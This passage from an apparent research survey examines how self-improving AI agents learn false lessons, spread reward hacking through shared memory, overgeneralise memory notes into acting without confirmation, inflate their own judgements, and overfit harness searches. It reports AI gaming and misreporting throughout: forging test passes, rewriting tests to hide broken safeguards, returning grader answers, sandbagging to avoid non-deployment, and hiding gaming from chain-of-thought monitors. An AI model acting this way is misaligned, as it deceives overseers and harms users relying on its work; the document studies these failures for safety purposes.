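Hidden causes still misled the agents in roughly 40% of the tests designed to expose them. CAMEL also assumes that features shared by entries from the same situation are irrelevant, but a shared feature such as standing at a fridge matters if the task is to cool a tomato. It reorders the results without changing their text, so a false lesson that closely matches the query can still reach the agent.

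### How cheating spreads through shared records

Agents that share a memory can also learn from each other's false successes, as Vaid's experiments with accepted cheats showed. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had learned to cheat during training. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a configuration file that made the testing program report failed tests as passed. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, usually ended the program early with a code that signalled success.

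In each round of the shared-memory experiment, a cheating agent and an ordinary agent separately attempted the same new task. The memory then stored both programs and the grader's verdicts, and the ordinary agent could consult them in later rounds. Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 picked up the cheating most often, and Claude Opus 5 less often. In a simpler experiment, the researchers showed each model ten accepted programs written by the agent that used the configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

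Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread after the original cheat has left. Suppose a small fraction x of the accepted programs are cheats, and each new agent sees k accepted programs chosen at random. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. If it then cheats successfully with probability θ, and agents that see no cheat pass honestly with probability u, the fraction of cheats among the next accepted programs is about

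x × kθ/u

Cheating grows if the multiplier kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. For example, if each agent sees five programs (k = 5) and θ is 10%, the multiplier is 0.63 when agents pass honestly 80% of the time (u = 0.8) and 1.25 when they do so 40% of the time (u = 0.4). Cheating therefore spreads more easily on hard tasks, where there are fewer honest successes to dilute it.

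In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating increased from one agent to the next. The agents also added comments justifying the early exit, which became more common and more persuasive along the chain. In the shared-memory experiment, an agent from the sixth step of such a chain spread cheating more effectively than the Gemma agent that had started it.

### Harmless instructions applied too widely

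A memory can cause harm even if the original action was right and nobody rewarded a shortcut. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers then gave the agent high-stakes tasks where inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and recorded in a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, the user asked the model to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied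 the configuration without comment in all ten runs with it.

The table shows how often agents acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios outside coding. They had either no memory, a full transcript of the earlier chore, or their own note about it:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
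| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For most models, much of the problem arose when the agent wrote the note. In a review of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. But the transcripts, though accurate, also made every model less careful, so the agents overgeneralised when reading their memories too. Notes that looked narrow were nearly as harmful as the broadest ones, with unsafe rates of 79.1% and 86.0% respectively, so checking a note's wording is not enough to establish that it is safe.

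Correct repairs can also teach an agent to hide faults. In another experiment, agents worked on correct programs with outdated tests, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such repairs, the agents received 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard. With its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so it no longer detected the fault in 82.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with transcripts. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role an administrator's rights, and agents often rewrote the test to require this. A later developer who fixed the permission check would then see the test fail.

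The same kind of notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but among runs that finished within the message limit, it rose from 22% to 34%.

Learned coding strategies can weaken an agent's refusals too. Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. The agent then refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

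Liang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to expose this failure, and their tests always loaded the memory, even when it was irrelevant. The results therefore show that harmless memories can have these effects, but not how often they do in real use. A system that retrieved only relevant notes might never give a note about deleting files to an agent handling a payment.

### Checking a memory before reuse

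One check is to replay a lesson on the decision that produced it. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, do this in a system that suggests products to a simulated user until the user accepts one or five rounds have passed. The system repeats the original session with the lesson added and compares the round in which it first recommends the right product. If m is that round without the lesson and m′ is that round with it, the score is

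- +1 if m′ is earlier than m, or +3 if m′ is the first round
- 0 if the two rounds are the same
- −1 if m′ is later than m, or −3 if m was the first round

The system keeps only lessons with a positive score. This removes lessons that don't help on the task they came from, though one could still get through if a single replay improved by chance. It could also expose the false lesson about regular customers, because a regular who got a refund would probably have given a high rating without one. But this works only if the simulated customer behaves like the real one.

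Replay can't detect a lesson that raises the rating without serving the goal. If customers rate an agent more highly for giving an undeserved refund, the refund lesson will pass every replay scored by ratings. Testing the lesson on new customers would not help if the system used the same ratings. Lee and colleagues describe one system that tests new skills on held-out tasks and another that revises or removes memories according to their later usefulness. Both approaches can reject lessons that don't carry over to new tasks, but they still need a measure of success that reflects the goal.

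A lesson can also fit its source task too closely. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hippo* that a correct result can hide faulty reasoning, and that a sequence of actions recorded from one task may transfer poorly to others. In the extreme case, a lesson could contain the answer to its source task and so pass a replay on that task.

The memory system Hippo makes several attempts at each task and compares them before it writes a lesson. A language model checks the reasoning behind each attempt, and Hippo treats a success with faulty reasoning as something to learn from, not as an example to copy. It also adds conditions to stored lessons when they overlap or conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Hippo scored 72.9% on WebArena, compared with 64.2% without memory and 64.4% with ReasoningBank. These scores show that the system as a whole helped, but they don't measure how many false lessons the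 comparisons caught.

Replaying a lesson under old conditions can also miss a change in the environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents records of successful household chores that used an older command format. The success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72.4% without the records to 20.1% with them. Converting 19 of the 877 lines to the current format raised the rate to 82.1%. Trying the commands in the current environment would have exposed the problem, which a replay in the old one would have missed.

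In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) have a separate agent review proposed notes after each task. Before saving a note, this agent can use read-only tools to check it against the current environment. On database questions, an agent without these tools recorded that one calculation gave 52.96 instead of the correct 96.23, and concluded that some other field or set of rows must be needed. With the tools, it recorded which tables to join and which rows to select. If a table had been renamed since the original task, it could also find the new name.

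Agents with the checked notes answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for agents without memory. But agents with unchecked notes reached 70%, and the uncertainty in the two results was much larger than the 3-point difference. The checks might matter more where notes are often wrong or out of date. Read-only tools also can't reveal the effect of an action that nobody has tried, such as refusing a refund.

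*COUNTERMEM* (2026) tries alternative actions after a failure and stores only the corrections that pass its test. Trying alternatives could show that a different action would have worked on the original task, but it requires an environment the system can safely reset. The paper then measures how much the stored corrections help on held-out tasks.

Having more reviewers read the same records is a weaker check. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) has two reviewers who must both approve a lesson, though neither runs it again, and warns that their agreement doesn't guarantee that the lesson is correct. In the shop example, both reviewers would see that 80% of refunded customers gave high ratings, compared with 50% of the others, but they couldn't get the missing information about regular customers from those figures.

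A test of whether an agent applies a memory too widely has to include a situation where the memory does not apply. *MemHarness* (2026) generates such situations by changing a single fact in a case where the memory does apply. If the memory is a note about deleting temporary files without confirmation, a tester might replace the temporary file with the only copy of a contract. The agent should delete the temporary file without asking, but ask before deleting the contract. But someone has to decide which facts to change, and a model that writes "do not ask for confirmation" after deleting a file may not test the note on a payment.

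## Whether a model can judge its own work or say when it has gamed a test

Replaying a lesson or trying it on new tasks requires a way to tell success from failure. When there is no answer key, developers often rely on the model's own judgement. Chen and colleagues found that in 20 of 90 studies that called their systems recursively self-improving, the system's own judgement helped guide the search. Such a system has to recognise a correct answer. To report its own gaming, it also needs the separate ability to identify how it got its score.

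### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. When it had accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the training made answers like the accepted one more likely. Zhou then checked the model against the answer key on 1,319 problems not used in training.

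The version with 4 billion parameters accepted 71.6% of its own answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs, while its true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run with the most detailed figures, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers throughout, but it went from accepting 65.1% of wrong answers to accepting 90.6%. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5 before training and by only 1.07 afterwards. After training, about 21% of accepted answers were right, barely more than the share of all answers that were right.

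The answers had changed as well as the judge. When Zhou used the untrained model as the judge throughout, its acceptance of wrong answers rose by a similar amount. The newer wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

As a control, Zhou ran the same training with a reward for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate moved by less than 1 point. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. The flat accuracy is also less striking given this control, because the model learned little from this short training even when the reward was perfect.

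Zhou had also kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without working through the problem. Low accuracy allows a larger gap between the pass rate and true accuracy, because that gap can be at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The danger is greater for a self-improving system when it works on tasks near the limit of its ability, where most of its attempts fail.

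A partial replication with Llama-3.1-8B as both answerer and judge showed the same pattern more weakly. At the start, Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so the training had fewer judging errors to reinforce. In three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two, so chance evidently affects whether the model learns to exploit the judge's weakness.

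Systems with fixed weights can have the same problem when they select among attempts. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that the model itself passed from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

### Why judges from other families accepted the errors

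Using a different model as the judge did not solve the problem in Zhou's tests. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to Llama, Gemma and larger Qwen judges that had played no part in its training. All of them accepted more of its wrong answers after training than before. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%.

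Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown a finished answer responds mostly to how plausible it looks, and that different models find similar things plausible. Training against one judge then produces errors that look right to the others too. All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, whereas about 497 would be expected if their verdicts were independent. The excess is some evidence of a shared weakness, but most of the unanimous mistakes would have occurred without one, because each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

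When Zhou rewarded the model for satisfying all three judges on the panel, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which played no part in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### How much a biased auditor adds to a gain

In their Proposition 2, Chen and colleagues work out how much a shared weakness distorts an evaluation. Let b be the amount by which the judge used during the search overrates a system. An auditor, meaning whoever grades the system afterwards, shares a fraction λ of that bias. If the auditor's other errors average out to zero for every system the search could select, then on average

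measured gain = true gain + λ × (b of final system − b of first system)

Zhou's judge overrated the model by 50.7 points before training (71.6 − 20.9) and by 73.6 points afterwards (93.8 − 20.2), so its bias grew by 22.9 points. The model's true score fell by 0.7 points. An auditor with λ = 0 would correctly report that loss, one with λ = 0.5 would report a gain of about 10.8 points, and one with λ = 1 would report a gain of 22.2 points.

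An auditor that overrates both versions equally can still measure a gain correctly, because the bias cancels out. Held-out tasks don't fix a growing bias, because the auditor has the same λ on the new tasks.

The published error rates for one run give a rough estimate of λ for each judge:

| Auditor | Gain it would have reported | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 20 points | 1 |
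| Qwen3-14B | 15 points | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 points | 0.3 |

Llama comes closest to the truth here partly because, after the training, it accepted fewer of the correct answers (65%, down from 75%), which offset some of the rise in wrong answers it accepted. It had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a small λ does not mean that a judge can tell which answers are right.

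The bias can also build up over a long search. If every accepted change raises b by at least 1 point, an auditor with λ = 0.5 will overstate the gain by at least 5 points after ten changes. Measuring λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to b, such as an answer key or an executable test, and open-ended work often has no such reference.

One source of bias is a judge's preference for its own output. Chen and colleagues report that this preference can persist even when the judge follows objective rubrics. Suppose a model adds 10 points to anything it wrote. It can still compare two of its own drafts fairly, but it will choose its own solution worth 65 points over a person's solution worth 70. If it uses such comparisons to maintain its memory, it will reject good corrections and keep its own worse lessons.

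Removing a system's own judge from the evaluation can show how much that judge affected the result. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the panel grading the system's mathematical proofs included its own evolved grader. Chen and colleagues note that without that grader, the system scored 4.03 and no longer appeared to beat a system designed by people, which scored 4.08. Another system, MASS, used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges improved, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests did not.

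### Solving the problem before judging the answer

Self-judgement worked much better when Zhou made the judge write down its own answer first. The judge's usual instructions already told it to solve each problem independently. When it was also told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a set of 128 problems. When it had to write "My answer:" and a solution before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the proposed answer the whole time.

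A judge that works out its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted a wrong answer on at most about 7% of them. Zhou also trained a model using a judge's verdicts as the reward, where the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

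These results depend on giving the judge extra room to reason, an advantage that a self-improving system may not have. The model that solved 93% of the problems as a judge had solved only 21% as an answerer, because Zhou had stopped it from reasoning when it answered. In the Gemma experiment, the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. A system that already reasons as much as it can about a task couldn't get that benefit.

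Without that advantage, writing a solution first can widen the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one. On the coding problems, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong, but shrank from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B. The method also needs an answer that can be compared exactly. A causal note such as "the word 'fair' made the reviewer lenient" has no such answer, and a model asked to explain the leniency from scratch might make the same mistake again.

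### Asking a model whether it followed the user's intent

A model that can't solve a problem may still correctly report that it cheated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already computed, and disabled part of the timing check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times.

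Those were ten answers about one plan, so they don't show how often o3 recognised gaming in general. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its gaming matched what the user wanted. Recognising gaming also didn't stop o3 from doing it. In another experiment, METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts.

METR asked models directly, but models disclose less when nobody asks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on coding tasks that included a test contradicting the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those (27%). A report that all the tests passed would have been true but would have omitted the conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated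 in 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238, so not all current models stay silent about such problems.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make such admissions more reliable. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission never reduces the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it gets both rewards.

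Across tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. That figure is out of all runs, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be a tenth if the model misbehaved in 44% of runs, and half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

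Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Afterwards, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. The model could instead point to the line of code that cheats, which is easy to verify. If the grader confirms honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

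OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the grader. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

This evidence is encouraging for failures that are easy to point out. But when a model falsely denies gaming, a grader has to find the fault unaided, which can be as hard as grading the original answer. A more capable model might learn which faults its grader can't find and deny only those. OpenAI's experiments were small and don't show whether models would stay honest after much more training.

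Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After the training, the model was more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but a developer would most need to know the motive. They also warn that a model may confess honestly only to the things it is asked about.

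Training a model to confess could also affect how it does its main task, because both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model does the task. This leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, including any tendency to game tests.

### Penalties that make models stop talking about shortcuts

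*HACKTRACE* (2026) compared a training penalty based on a model's own reports of gaming with penalties from detectors trained on its behaviour. Late in one set of training runs, the model cheated in about 1% of attempts under every penalty, but it solved the problem honestly in 16.4% of attempts under the self-report penalty, compared with about 20% under the others. The difference arose because in some runs the model stopped producing solutions at all. In related runs, a self-report detector fitted to more complete labels did not cause this decline, so better labels may avoid the problem.

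Penalising a model's reasoning can hide its gaming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, discusses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to gaming became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with gaming became 26% more frequent. The share of gaming that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

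If gaming rose by 26%, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones grew from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, those words stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

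Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It warns that training against a model's written reasoning can make deliberate gaming look like an honest error, because the reasoning no longer mentions the intention. Later models could also inherit the habit if developers train them on that reasoning. METR suggests that when a monitor catches gaming, developers should fix the flaw in the grader instead of punishing the model.

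A self-improving system can create the same pressure without any training penalty. If it discards every variant that reports its own gaming, variants that game without reporting it stay in the archive and can have descendants. These include variants that fail to report gaming only because an edit removed the instruction to report problems. To avoid this, developers could keep that instruction outside the code the system can edit, and use reports of gaming to correct the score or the grader without deleting the variants that made them.

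### When the model believes in its own shortcut

Asking a model whether it gamed a test can work only if the model recognises what it did. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was almost always because they were confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because they hadn't noticed a mistake. Many of the false lessons in stored knowledge come from the same kind of confusion. For example, the web-browsing agent that stored its rough estimate of driving distances as a reliable method could sincerely say that it had not cheated.

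Suppose a model reports no gaming in 95% of honest successes and in 10% of cases where it detects that it gamed the test. A clean report then multiplies the odds of an honest success by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. But if the model misclassifies its shortcut as a sound method, it will report no gaming 95% of the time, just as it does for honest successes, and a clean report won't change the odds. If the model detects half of its gaming and misclassifies the other half, a clean report multiplies the odds by only about 1.8.

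Screening by confession also changes which errors remain. Suppose a memory contains 20 lessons the model knows are tricks and 20 shortcuts it mistakes for sound lessons. If it confesses to 18 of the tricks and one of the shortcuts, removing those leaves 2 tricks and 19 shortcuts. Asking again would find very little, and the lack of new confessions could give false confidence in the remaining lessons.

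A model can game a test without meaning to. For measurement purposes, the US standards agency NIST treats any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model did not intend to cheat. Whoever corrects the system still needs to know whether the model recognised the problem, because a model that cheats knowingly may need different training, while a mistaken one needs evidence that its method fails.

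Some cases fall in between, where a model describes its shortcut accurately but doesn't call it a problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they exploited them. In 113 runs (17%), the agent questioned whether its method was valid. In another 291 (43%), it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.

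Many of those 291 agents might answer "no" if asked whether they had cheated, although their own descriptions would show a reader what had happened. It may therefore be more useful to have an agent record, when it stores the lesson and still has the details, which features of the task its method relies on. In the remaining 277 runs (41%), the agent neither identified the shortcut nor questioned the method, so someone would have had to read the code or test it on data without the planted shortcut to find the problem.

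## Agent improvements that disappear on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can easily test an agent on data without its shortcut when they planted the shortcut themselves, but in an ordinary self-improvement run, nobody knows which shortcuts the agent has learned. Held-out tasks may not expose these shortcuts, because the tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the development tasks and share its format and grader. A harder test is to run the improved agent, unchanged, on benchmarks that were not used to develop it. Several groups did this in 2026 for harness evolution, in which a program repeatedly rewrites the harness around a fixed language model and keeps the rewrites that score best.

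### How a search overfits

In each round of a typical search, a language model proposes new versions of the harness, and the program tests them on the same development tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this goes wrong. The search can fit the benchmark, for example by adding instructions that suit its grading scheme. It can mistake noise for improvement, because the best of many candidates may have had a lucky run. It can also make the harness needlessly complex, since the score doesn't reward removing a useless instruction, even though the model has to read it on every task.

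The effect of luck can be large. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, show that if a search keeps the best of K candidates, its score will on average overstate its true quality by at most

s × √(2 ln K)

where s measures the noise in each score. On their travel-planning benchmark, which scores plans from 0 to 1, s was about 0.023 for a single run of the development tasks. The best of 26 candidates could therefore look up to 0.059 better than it was. Averaging four runs halves this figure.

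### The legal-work experiment

Xia and colleagues compared five search methods on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 160 legal tasks. In each task, the agent receives a folder of documents and has to produce the required files. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checks these files against 20 to 100 criteria, and the score is the percentage met. The searches used 120 tasks for development, and the other 40 were held out.

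The researchers then ran the final agents on three unfamiliar benchmarks of professional work. JobBench grades files against a weighted list of criteria, GDPval measures how often judges prefer the agent's work to a human expert's, and APEX-Agents puts the agent in a simulated office with files, mail and calendars. All the methods started from the same agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, and could test the same number of candidates:

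| Method | Development tasks | Held-out legal tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 89.4 | 86.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 |

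RRSI, the researchers' own method, gained the least on the development tasks but the most on the unfamiliar benchmarks, where it raised the average from 39.7 to 43.6. Meta-Harness gained the most on the development tasks but reached only 40.6 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. HarnessX matched the unmodified agent on those benchmarks, while AHE and TTHE scored below it, at 39.2 and 38.0.

None of this showed up on the held-out legal tasks, where all five methods improved scores and Meta-Harness and RRSI tied. An instruction that fits the grading scheme helps on every task graded that way, including tasks the search never used. Improvement on the held-out tasks was therefore about as likely whether the agent had learned something general or had only learned to fit the grading scheme.

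The final harnesses suggest why the results differed. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method, which began by telling the agent that a strict rubric would grade its file and went on to headings such as citation, severity and recommended fix. TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI had accepted four edits. One made the agent recheck its coverage and depth before finishing. The other three ran small checks on the finished file for problems such as a figure missing from the output that was in the source documents, which is a fault in most office work regardless of who grades it.

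### Limits on what the search can propose

RRSI limits how many edits a candidate can combine. In round t of T, the limit is

b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

rounded to a whole number. In the legal experiment it fell from three edits to one over 20 rounds. Every edit in a candidate gets credit for the candidate's whole gain, so a useless edit can share the credit with two good ones, much as Eurisko's H59 did. With one edit per candidate, only noise can make a useless edit look good.

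For every candidate it evaluates, the program also records which part of the harness changed, the hypothesis behind each edit, the code, and the effect on score and cost. The proposing model reads this record and can avoid ideas that have already failed. If the score has not risen by more than the noise in three rounds, the program reserves one of the next two candidates for a part of the harness it hasn't yet changed. The result can contradict a hypothesis because the proposing model states it before the test, whereas the hyperagent wrote its explanations afterwards. A higher score still doesn't confirm that an edit worked for the stated reason.

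Before a candidate runs, a critic model reads its code and rejects anything that refers to particular tasks, names, values or answers in the benchmark. This prevents a candidate with leaked benchmark details from earning an inflated score that later rounds would build on.

The critic is Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that proposes the changes and does the tasks, so it may well approve the proposer's mistakes. There is also little evidence that it catches leaks. In a separate coding experiment, it screened 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, because the edit changed a different part of the harness from the one it declared. Either no candidate contained a leak or the critic missed some. A researcher could test the critic by planting benchmark-specific edits among harmless ones, as Wang, Zhang and Shao did to test auditors of tampering. The hardest leaks to catch would probably resemble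 Meta-Harness's working method, which described the grading scheme without naming a task.

### Limits on what the search can keep

A candidate that passes the critic must then clear a noise floor:

candidate's score ≥ best score so far − δ

The researchers set δ by evaluating the unmodified agent repeatedly and measuring how much its scores varied. For the legal tasks this was about 0.4 points. Because the floor depends on the best score so far, small losses can't add up. If it depended on the previous version's score, ten losses of 0.4 points could lower the score by 4 points, though each would look like noise. The floor doesn't formally control the errors that arise when a search reuses the same tasks for 20 rounds.

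If the gain is larger than δ, the candidate must also satisfy a cost rule:

relative increase in tokens ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score

For the legal tasks, β₀ was 0.10 and β₁ was 35.4, with scores expressed as fractions. A gain of one point (0.01) therefore allowed up to 45% more tokens. For gains no larger than δ, the program instead favours candidates that save tokens or introduce a new type of component.

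Two candidates from the first round of the coding experiment show how these rules work together. Both reminded the agent to verify its work before finishing. One succeeded in 7 more of the 178 runs than the starting agent, and the program accepted it. The other succeeded in 3 more, which was no more than the noise, so the program gave it no credit for its score and rejected it for its 26% higher cost. Luck may have decided which of these very similar edits was accepted, because they differed by only four runs and two evaluations of the same unmodified agent could differ by three.

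The last check is pruning. If no edit to a component has produced a gain in the last four rounds, the program prompts the proposing model to remove it. This standard is lenient because any gain above zero counts, so a component with no effect would show at least one gain in three measurements about 88% of the time. The rule also marks a useful component for removal if no candidate has changed it for four rounds. But the version without the component must still clear the noise floor, so pruning also serves as the deletion test that would have exposed H59.

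### What happened without the checks

Xia and colleagues repeated the legal experiment without the limits on proposals, without the limits on selection, and without either:

| Version | Development tasks | Average on unfamiliar benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No checks | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
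| No limits on selection | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All checks | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Removing either group raised the development score and lowered the average elsewhere, which is good evidence that both groups help. A second run of the full method reached 43.7, but the paper reports no repeat runs for the reduced versions, so the sizes of the differences are less certain. It also never removed one check at a time, so the critic might contribute a lot or nothing.

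The three unfamiliar benchmarks were also less independent than they look. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded the legal tasks, also graded APEX-Agents and supplied half of each JobBench score, so a habit that this judge rewarded could have raised several results. But GDPval used three other judges, and RRSI gained 3.5 points there. In a separate experiment on engineering design, simulators did the grading, so a judge's bias can't explain the result. A harness developed on one benchmark raised the score on another from 17.7 to 22.0, though the 95% interval for that gain was wide, from 1.1 to 12.1 points.

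Extra computation could explain some of the improvement, since the final legal agent used 55% more tokens than the unmodified one. But it can't explain all of it, because the earlier methods used even more tokens and gained less. A fairer baseline would give the unmodified agent the same number of tokens, for example by letting it attempt each task more than once.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made that comparison for AHE on 89 command-line tasks, with three models and a budget of five rounds or attempts. Letting each model choose the best of five attempts with the original harness raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness evolution lowered it to 67.4%. Harness evolution did better in long games. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement by 80%.

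### A research agent with hidden grades

Varying the development tasks can also discourage overfitting. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch from five benchmarks in different domains, so an edit has to work on all of them. AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, combines hidden grades with varied tasks, which cover machine learning, algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and harness design.

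The agent sees a public score while it works on each task. After spending a fixed dollar budget, it submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. An outer loop rewrites the agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if its average private grade is the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't get a better grade by spending more.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and rejected had a higher public score than the current best. A search guided by that score would have accepted them, though noise in the private grades may have caused some of the rejections.

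The private grade chose the winners, so it is still a development score. The researchers therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks, each with its own scale:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Final agent | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Engineers' agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

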